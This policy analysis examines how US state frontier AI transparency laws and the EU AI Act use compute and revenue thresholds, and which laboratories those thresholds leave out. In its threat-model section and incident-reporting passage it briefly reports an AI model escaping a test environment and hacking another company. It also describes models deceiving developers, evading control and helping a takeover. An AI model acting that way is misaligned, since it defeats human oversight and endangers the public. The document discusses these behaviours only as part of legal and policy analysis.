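# Who Frontier AI Transparency Laws Leave Out, and What That Costs When Capability Is Widely Held

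## What is a frontier transparency law, and why is it thought to help in any scenario?

A frontier transparency law requires the companies that build the most advanced AI models to tell the public or the government how they assess and manage severe risks. It mostly leaves them free to decide which models to build and how safe those models must be. The first such law in the United States was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, signed that September. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois had approved SB 315 by mid-2026. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires more than disclosure, but it includes similar duties, which a voluntary Code of Practice spells out.

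The US Congress has passed nothing comparable. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The only federal contribution it found up to June 2026 was a voluntary scheme that lets companies show the government their models before release.

### Models, compute and weights

Frontier transparency laws build on the term "foundation model," which SB 53 defines as a model that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many tasks. Chatbots and coding assistants run on foundation models. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. One example is Mythos, which Anthropic released to a restricted group in April 2026. According to CSIS, it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help.

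"Most capable" is a poor legal test because a company could not tell in advance whether the law would apply to it. The state laws therefore use training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes, usually written as FLOP, for floating-point operations. (CSIS defines the unit as operations "per second", but that would measure a chip's speed.) A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas test results come only afterwards. But compute measures how much calculation went into training a model, and legislators use it as a proxy for how dangerous the model is.

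How a company releases a model determines how much control it keeps. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor users' requests, refuse some, or withdraw the model altogether. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Openness in this sense differs from transparency. Researchers who have the weights can study the model itself, but the weights don't show them which tests the developer ran before release or what worried its staff.

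### The California Report

SB 53 grew out of Governor Newsom's September 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have created new liability for harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom then asked three senior scholars to work out what California should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out of that request in June 2025, and the legislature cited it in the findings that open SB 53.

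The report's case for disclosure starts from how little outsiders know about AI companies. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored 14 major developers on their openness in 2024. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers do to reduce them, and 15% for what happens once people use the models. They compare this with the tobacco and oil industries, where companies held evidence of harm that the public lacked while policy was taking shape, though they say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Governments face what an earlier international report called an evidence dilemma, in which measures taken early may prove useless, but by the time there is proof it may be too late. Compulsory disclosure is attractive because it produces the missing evidence without governments having to settle the argument first.

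Transparency laws may also give companies an incentive to improve. If companies must publish their safety practices and somebody checks them, Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top", because people will be able to see which companies do less than their rivals. The checking is essential because, they argue, transparency is often not enough to hold companies accountable without outside verification. They also take seriously the complaint of "transparency washing", in which companies disclose their practices instead of changing them. Illinois requires an outside audit, but SB 53 as passed does not.

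### Five kinds of duty

This report uses California's statute as its example because it contains all five duties that matter here. Some apply to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model. The rest apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with high revenue.

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if a model has them, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The law sets no standard for the contents, but the company must follow what it has written and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Outsiders can then see what limits the company has set for itself and hold it to them.

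Many companies wrote such documents before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve. Nine of the twelve set thresholds of dangerous capability, and eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development. For example, OpenAI's threshold for biology is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Outsiders can ask whether a model has reached a threshold that specific. Some of the other policies are much vaguer.

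Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report only has to give a website, a contact, a release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. It doesn't have to include anything about the model's dangers. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Readers can learn from these summaries whether the company applied its framework to that model.

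Under California's frontier AI law, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are at immediate risk. The text of the statute puts this duty on all frontier developers and limits only the fines to large ones, although *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes it as a duty of large developers. The paper is right that the bar for reporting is high. A developer need not report a model that escapes the developer's control without injuring anyone, unless the model deceived the developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk or did damage on a catastrophic scale. The reports go to officials, and the public gets an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, starting in January 2027.

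Companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. A large frontier developer must therefore send the same state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the summaries are now confidential. So the state may learn about a danger from an unreleased model, but nobody else will unless officials decide to warn them.

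**Whistleblower protection.** If employees who work on the risk of critical incidents tell the authorities or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger to the public, a frontier developer may not punish them for it. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. A company writes its own frameworks, reports and summaries, and often only an employee is in a position to say that one of them is false or incomplete. Legislators removed contractors from the protection. New York's law has no whistleblower protection, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

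### Four ways it could go wrong

A threat model describes who or what could cause an AI catastrophe, and by what steps. Four threat models recur in the debate.

In one scenario, a leading laboratory loses control of a system that can work around the people overseeing it and that pursues aims nobody gave it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, considers this more likely than not if developers keep racing as they are now. The warning signs it cites include an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company.

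In *misuse by outsiders*, someone with no connection to the developer uses a model, including a stolen or downloaded copy, to make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. In METR's survey, biological weapons and cyberattacks are among the threats companies' policies cover most often.

Some failures arise from competition among many developers. Each developer cuts back on testing or hides its progress because it expects rivals to do the same, and the harm comes from this pattern more than from any one company's decision. The danger grows as more developers have comparable capabilities and as their governments trust each other less.

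In a *seizure of power by a few*, a company's leaders or a faction in a government use AI systems that obey them to take control of everyone else. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, published a scenario of this kind in 2025 titled "How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world".

SB 53 covers some of these dangers better than others. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. This covers loss of control and a large part of misuse. The definition does not mention racing and probably excludes a model that faithfully carries out its owner's coup, so any help disclosure provides against those two dangers is a by-product.

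### The claim that transparency helps regardless

Supporters of these laws often argue that a government can adopt them without first deciding which future scenario to worry about. The best evidence for this argument is the range of people who agree with it. In October 2024, just after the SB 1047 veto, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had disagreed about that bill, made a joint proposal in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

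A broader agreement came a year later. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon surpasses humanity. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the five wrote together for the magazine Asterisk, called for compulsory disclosure of safety measures, independent audits and stronger whistleblower protections. They agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and that transparency is "broadly beneficial in a variety of worldviews", even if AI never learns to improve itself.

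Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that developers hold much of the information needed to manage the risks. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* presents disclosure as a way to gather evidence while people still disagree about whether catastrophe is likely. Anthropic has an interest here, because it already published much of what it proposed to make compulsory. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* counts Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, among the supporters.

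Kapoor and colleagues agreed that transparency is robust across forecasts of how fast and how far AI will advance. The claim that it is also robust across threat models needs a separate argument for each threat. In the usual arguments, outsiders who can see a laboratory's test results may notice that it is losing control of a system. If they know what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, they can prepare for misuse. Rivals who can see each other's work have less reason to race. A small group will also find it harder to seize power with a capability that everybody knows it has. A later section examines whether these arguments hold when many developers have the capability.

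The word "transparency" also covers very different amounts of disclosure. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". His group's 2026 plan for delaying superintelligence would have the United States and China open their AI research to each other, which the podcast host Kevin Frazier of Lawfare described as a way to prevent racing. A supplement to that plan, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, covers who should get real-time access to data centres. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that openness on this scale would radically simplify writing and enforcing rules for AI alignment. The published frameworks and confidential quarterly summaries in existing laws disclose far less, so arguments for this much openness only partly support those laws.

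A disclosure duty, whether weak or strong, yields information only about the developers who owe it, the covered developers. The claim that transparency helps in every scenario therefore assumes that the dangerous models belong to covered developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would deliberately build that assumption into law, arguing that statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss key players, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom had raised a similar worry when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so. In SB 53, the legislature itself found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may "in the future" pose significant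 catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

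## Which developers and models do the laws cover?

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer's duties depend on how much compute it used to train its models and how much revenue it had the year before. Duties under the EU AI Act don't depend on revenue, and the Act's main compute threshold is ten times lower.

California's law has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and copy most of their definitions word for word from California's. The two thresholds that determine which developers are covered are identical in all three states, and the laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will offer them in all three states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI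 Safety Law* (2026) calls it a patchwork. The first description is more accurate about which developers the laws reach.

### What counts toward each line

California's statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies the 10^26-operation threshold to the combined total from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning is training by rewarding good results. A company that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on a first run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has made a frontier model, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

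Some duties begin before a model is fully trained, because California and New York cover anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute. Illinois leaves out the wording about intent, which could matter if a company abandoned a large training run halfway.

The release report is due later, when the developer makes the model available for outsiders to use. A frontier developer that keeps its model in-house does not have to produce one. A large developer must still send its internal-use summaries, but a smaller one does not have to send anything unless a critical safety incident occurs.

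A frontier developer counts as large if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year, whether or not the money came from AI. The total includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. A laboratory with no sales is a large frontier developer if it is controlled by a conglomerate with revenue above that threshold, but the conglomerate's revenue doesn't count if it holds only a minority stake without control. Because the test uses the preceding year's revenue, a company whose 2027 revenue passes $500 million in March stays in the smaller tier until January 2028.

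New York's original RAISE Act defined large developers by compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, so companies with modest sales don't count as large developers. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and a later one $3 million. New York exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. New York and Illinois also define a "person" in terms of individuals, companies and nongovernmental organizations, so a government laboratory that trained a frontier model would probably have no obligations under either law.

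The EU AI Act covers a wider group of developers, giving every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market some basic duties, with exemptions for certain open-source models. The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once a model's training passes 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less dangerous than expected for its training compute. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, a power no official in the three states has.

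In the table below, developers in the upper tier owe the basic duties as well.

| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Basic duties | Added duties in the upper tier | Maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force January 1, 2026) | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million, for the upper tier | Basic release report; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; no retaliation against whistleblowers | Published framework; risk-assessment summaries; internal-use summaries; anonymous internal reporting channel | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
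| New York RAISE Act (in force January 1, 2027) | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million, for the upper tier | Basic release report; incident reports within 72 hours; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Published framework; risk-assessment summaries; internal-use summaries; ownership statement and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement |
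| Illinois SB 315 (in force January 1, 2027) | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million, for the upper tier | As in New York, plus no retaliation against whistleblowers | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit and an anonymous internal reporting channel; framework and audit start in 2028 | As in New York |
| EU AI Act (model duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | More than 10^25, for the upper tier | None | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training data | Notice to the Commission; model evaluation; assessment and reduction of systemic risks; serious-incident reports; cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, in both tiers |

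Illinois will require release reports and incident reports from 2027 and frameworks from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary could leave the impression that release reports also wait until 2028, but the statute sets no later date for either kind of report. For a year, Illinois will therefore require large developers to summarize assessments they made under a framework that it doesn't yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires a framework.

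### Duties without fines

California's fines apply only to large frontier developers, as do those in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A smaller developer breaks the law in all three states if it publishes no release report, conceals a critical safety incident or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, but it faces no civil penalty under these acts.

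In New York and Illinois, only large frontier developers have to file an ownership statement, but both laws set a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without filing one. Neither statute defines a large frontier model, and the penalty's broader wording is probably the result of loose drafting.

Employees have more recourse than the state does. In California, a covered employee can sue any frontier developer for retaliation, whatever its revenue, and can seek a court order against the company and attorney's fees. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits over violations of their acts, but California does not. Illinois's SB 315 does protect employees by amending the state's general Whistleblower Act to cover disclosures about AI safety violations. An attorney general might also try to pursue a smaller developer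 under a general law, such as one against deceptive business practices. California's statute leaves room for this by making its duties cumulative with those under other laws.

The missing fine matters little for release reports, since a smaller developer's report contains nothing about danger anyway, but it matters much more for incident reports. If a model at a small laboratory caused deaths, or deceived its developers in a way that raised catastrophic risk, the incident report might be the state's only early notice. The laboratory would have strong commercial reasons to stay quiet, and the penalty clause would do nothing to offset them.

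The state fines are modest even for large developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million under the EU AI Act, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

### Four invented companies

Consider four American companies that each sell access to a general-purpose model in all three states and in Europe.

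Alder trained its model with 4 × 10^26 operations and had $6 billion in revenue last year. It is a large frontier developer in every state and has every obligation in the table. Its model is in the upper tier in Europe. In most of the debate about these laws, people assume a company like Alder.

Birch used 2 × 10^26 operations but had only $80 million in revenue. That makes it a frontier developer but not a large one, so it has to provide only the basic report when it releases the model. Suppose Birch's own tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Birch may not lie about this in any of the three states, but no state law requires it to run such a test, publish the result, or report it to officials. The EU AI Act does require Birch to evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks, so European officials could learn things about this American company that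 California officials would not.

Cedar is a profitable company with $3 billion in revenue and a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. It has no obligations under the state laws, even if its model is better than Alder's at finding software vulnerabilities. The revenue threshold matters only for developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so Cedar would not be covered at any revenue. California and Illinois "encourage" developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the compute threshold, but don't require it. In Europe, Cedar's model is well inside the upper tier.

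Dogwood is a startup with $20 million in revenue that trained its model with 4 × 10^24 operations. No state law applies to it. It has the basic European duties and would take on the heavier ones only if the Commission designated its model.

The main state duties apply to neither Birch nor Cedar, but that could change much faster for Cedar. Cedar would become a large frontier developer on the day it began a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. Birch would become one only after a full calendar year of high revenue, however powerful its next model is. Under New York's original compute-based test, Birch might already have been in the upper tier.

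### How many models cross the lines

Very few models exceed the American state threshold of 10^26 operations. CSIS counted three in May 2026, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how developers train their models. It counted about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, so the EU threshold of 10^25 covered about six times as many models as the state threshold. Companies have released stronger models since then, so both counts are probably higher now.

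The counts are estimates, because leading developers often don't publish their training compute. Outsiders have to reconstruct it. One method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of the time the chips were doing useful work. Another uses a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data. For a model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens, this gives

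6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the state line. If the developer really used 12 trillion tokens, the answer is 7.2 × 10^25, and the model is a long way under it. An outsider could easily be wrong by that much. The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, which the statutes count and about which companies disclose even less.

The total can change a good deal depending on how one treats weak evidence. In June 2025 Epoch AI said it had identified more than thirty models it believed were above 10^25 FLOP. Almost a year later, CSIS gave a figure of about eighteen. The most likely reason for the gap is that Epoch included models for which it had only rough estimates. If so, CSIS's figure is better read as a minimum.

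No state law will resolve this by itself, because none requires developers to disclose their training compute. From 2027, New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed ownership statements, so the public will know which companies accept that they belong in the upper tier. Neither state will publish a similar list of smaller frontier developers. If a company like Birch publishes no release report, outsiders can't tell whether its model is below the compute threshold or the company is ignoring the law. New York's regulator could help, because it can add reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. California's Department of Technology must advise on the definitions every year and consider how easily outsiders can verify that a developer is covered.

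The European Commission should have better information. A provider must notify it within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that a model will cross it, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. That list would still depend on providers measuring their own compute honestly.

### The federal bills

Two proposals in Congress would change these tiers and largely take the subject away from the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its frontier provisions covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification organizations, and it would have restricted state laws for three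 years. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over that restriction. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours.

On July 23 the same sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as a product of the broader framework. The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts developers into three tiers, using both revenue and spending on AI over the previous 36 months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the tiers as follows.

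- A frontier developer has trained, or begun training, a model above the compute line. It would owe release reports and incident reports.
- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. It would have to publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, undergo a yearly compliance audit, register with the Department of Commerce and report on risks from internal use.
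- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. A federally licensed organization would have to assess, at least every six months, whether its safety measures are adequate.

Under these tiers, Birch would be a large frontier developer if it had spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years, because its $80 million in revenue exceeds the much lower federal threshold. It would then have to publish the framework and undergo the audit it now avoids. A laboratory that had spent as much but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The combined test can also exclude a rich company. A retailer with billions in revenue that trained a frontier model for $300 million would be large under the state laws, but not under the bill if it had spent little else on AI. Cedar, which is below the compute threshold, would still have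 no obligations.

The bill is stricter with developers in the lowest tier than the state laws are. Any frontier developer that broke the disclosure rules could face a penalty of $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorized access to its weights. The state laws count those incidents only if they result in injury or death. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model made by a developer in any tier if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

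One of the lowest tier's duties may require little in practice. The bill requires every frontier developer to include catastrophic-risk assessments in its release report, but only those "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue." A developer in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework, and without one it could argue that it has no assessments to include.

In exchange for these duties, the bill would preempt, or override, some state AI law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says no state could impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reports for frontier AI. The clause appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new," because the summary names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. The summary doesn't mention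 a three-year limit like the one in the June draft. States could still apply their general laws, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

All three state laws already allow officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, most directly for incident reports. Illinois allows this only if the federal standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. These clauses let each state decide whether to accept a federal standard, but federal preemption would take away that choice.

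The bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had not moved further as of early September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The June draft was never a formal bill.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in this form, Cedar's position could become harder to change. Federal officials could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The preemption clause might also block a state from extending disclosure to models trained with 10^25 operations, because the summary's wording protects "AI developers" in general, not only those above the federal thresholds. Courts would have to decide what "frontier AI" covers in that clause. If they read it broadly, California could no longer pass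 the additional law that its legislature said it might need for smaller companies and models behind the frontier.

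## Which laboratories does a revenue threshold leave out?

Once a developer has passed 10^26 training operations, only its revenue determines whether the three state laws make it publish anything about the dangers of its models. But revenue is weak evidence of whether a company can build a dangerous model, because investors can pay for the chips and engineers it needs.

A revenue threshold can err in both directions. Because it counts sales of every kind, a bank that trained a frontier model could qualify as a large frontier developer because of its lending revenue. *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post written while the bill was pending, cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, but concedes that almost none of them will train a frontier model because licensing one is so much cheaper. The more important error is leaving out a laboratory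 that can spend billions of dollars before it sells anything. The laws treat it as small for all of that time and for a while afterwards, because they use the previous year's sales.

### A laboratory funded by investors

Elm, a fifth invented company, has raised $4 billion from investors. None of them controls it, so their revenue doesn't count toward Elm's. It spends $700 million on AI research and development in 2026 and $1.6 billion in 2027, including $300 million on computing for a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Its sales are zero in 2026, $30 million in 2027 and $650 million in 2028.

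- On March 1, 2027, Elm begins the training run and becomes a frontier developer, with the lower tier's duties on incident reports, truthful statements and, in California and Illinois, whistleblowers.
- On October 1, 2027, it releases the model and publishes the basic release report.
- On January 1, 2028, nothing changes, because its 2027 revenue was only $30 million.
- On January 1, 2029, it becomes a large frontier developer and takes on the upper tier's duties, including the published framework, the internal-use summaries and, in Illinois, the yearly audit. It can also now be fined.

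The fuller duties therefore begin 22 months after training starts and 15 months after release. Some of the missing information may never be published. A large developer must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model, so Elm would not have to do this for the model it released in 2027 unless it later released a substantially modified version.

If Elm never sold anything, it would stay in the lower tier indefinitely. If it also kept its model in-house to speed up its own research, it would never have to submit the confidential summaries of internal risk, even though that duty best fits such a company.

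Young companies seldom publish their revenue or training compute, so it is hard to say which real laboratories are in Elm's position. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, and the five it names (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) all have large revenues. In July 2026 Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in annual revenue. The magazine countered that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital, and that a handful of promising startups could arguably qualify. If so, those startups will for a time have the capital but not yet the sales.

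### How the figure reached $500 million

How to decide which models to cover was one of the main disputes in 2024 over SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The version that Newsom vetoed applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so a company with no revenue could meet both conditions.

On July 8, 2025, SB 53 had no financial test. Anyone who had begun training a model above the compute threshold was a "large developer" with the full set of duties. A revenue test was introduced at a hearing on July 16. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups."

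The committee credited the figure to a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. But Anthropic had suggested two tests, revenue of around $100 million a year or spending of around $1 billion a year on research and development or capital. The committee adopted only the revenue test, though the spending test would have covered Elm. It presented the change as a response to the California Report's warning that compute alone is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate. The report had recommended compute as an easy first filter for finding developers who might deserve closer scrutiny. A second filter based on what the models can do would have followed that advice better than one based on revenue.

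By September 2 the threshold was $500 million, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of that day's text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists the increase among several changes meant "to address opposition concerns." Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said at a hearing on September 11 that the last amendments came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and other interested parties. The hearing transcript, in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), contains no explanation for the fivefold increase.

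The September changes added duties for some developers and removed them for others. A company with $80 million in revenue would have had no duties under the July amendments, but the final law requires it to produce a basic release report and report incidents. A company with $300 million in revenue is free of most of the duties it would have had under the July amendments.

Legislators also removed a provision in the July text that would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, provided the definition covered "well-resourced large developers at the frontier." Elm has billions of dollars and a frontier model, so the Attorney General could probably have covered it without a new statute. The Department of Technology now makes recommendations to the Legislature instead, with the first due by January 1, 2027.

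A separate clause in the July text covered developers who didn't fit that description. If the Attorney General found that "less well-resourced developers," or developers significantly behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to promptly send the Legislature a proposal for managing that risk, but could not add those developers by regulation. The clause disappeared along with the rulemaking power, leaving only the Legislature's finding that another law may someday be needed for smaller companies. The Department of Technology could still recommend a lower threshold, but it has no specific duty to propose a plan for small developers.

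The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered a company like Elm. It treated a developer as large once it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such training. Elm's first run alone would have cost three times that. The 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold, which Morrison Foerster notes may make it easier for developers to comply in several states. The new test leaves out investor-funded laboratories whose revenue is below the threshold.

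### Arguments for and against the threshold

Wiener defended the threshold mainly on grounds of cost. He told the September hearing that he did not want to give startups the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI, because startups might lack the resources. *More on SB 53* opposes the law but accepts a practical case for the exemption. Compliance programs are expensive, and if every newcomer needed one, the law could protect incumbents from competition.

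This is a good argument for sparing most startups, but most startups never train a model with 10^26 operations. In his own statement supporting the bill, Wiener says that companies working at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a LessWrong post about the earlier bill, called it "Obvious Nonsense" to say that a developer spending over $100 million on compute was too small to comply. The groups backing SB 53 wrote in a letter, quoted in the California Legislature's floor analysis of *SB 53* (2025), that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. Elm could afford to meet those requirements. Concern for new entrants justifies some test of size, but it isn't a reason to base that test on revenue.

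A high revenue threshold also lets officials concentrate on the largest companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that regulators will have little time or technical skill to spare, and that dividing these among too many companies would make regulation worse. That would be a serious objection to covering hundreds of startups, but only a handful of companies are above the compute threshold, so reading a few more frameworks would add little to regulators' work.

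Revenue is useful as a rough measure of how many people and businesses depend on a company's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a widely used AI system to a large bank, because one successful attack on it could cause failures across the economy. A laboratory without customers can't cause that kind of damage, but it can lose control of a model on its own servers, and a laboratory with a single malicious customer can contribute to a biological attack. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk centres on dangers like these, and revenue is a poor measure of them.

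*More on SB 53* states the main objection: "A 10^26-FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, raised a related worry in September that dangerous actors might have less than $500 million and stay "under the radar." Wiener replied that any law has to strike a balance, that smaller frontier developers would still have some obligations, and that somebody can always ignore the law. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that the whistleblower protections would help employees report dangers.

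Wiener's last point is fair about criminals, but it doesn't help much with Elm, which would probably publish a framework if the law required one. Whistleblowing is a partial substitute at best, because it depends on an employee recognizing a specific and substantial danger and being willing to report it. It also won't give outsiders a routine account of what the company tested.

Critics also object that the obligations begin abruptly at the threshold. *More on SB 53* says economists generally dislike such cut-offs because they distort how firms grow, citing French rules that begin at fifty employees. Brookings defends the design as a way to avoid burdening the wider industry, but reports a worry that companies will deliberately keep their revenue below $500 million. That worry seems overstated. A company is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a framework or risking a modest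 fine, and splitting into subsidiaries won't work because affiliates' revenue counts too. The cut-off has a bigger effect on what the public learns, since a developer with $499 million in revenue can release a model without publishing any risk assessment, while one with $501 million must publish a summary of its own.

### Spending as an alternative

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, would replace the model-based trigger. They call it entity-based regulation, because a company's characteristics determine whether the law applies. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, so an insurer's spending on claims-processing software would not. Because planned spending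 counts too, the law could cover a new laboratory before it trained anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan draw the idea from financial regulation. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because bad management can make a bank's products risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, and a law that covered only the properties of models would miss both failures. They suggest that developers could disclose major new capabilities at regular intervals, including those of models still in training, instead of waiting for a release. This would be especially useful when a laboratory doesn't release its best model.

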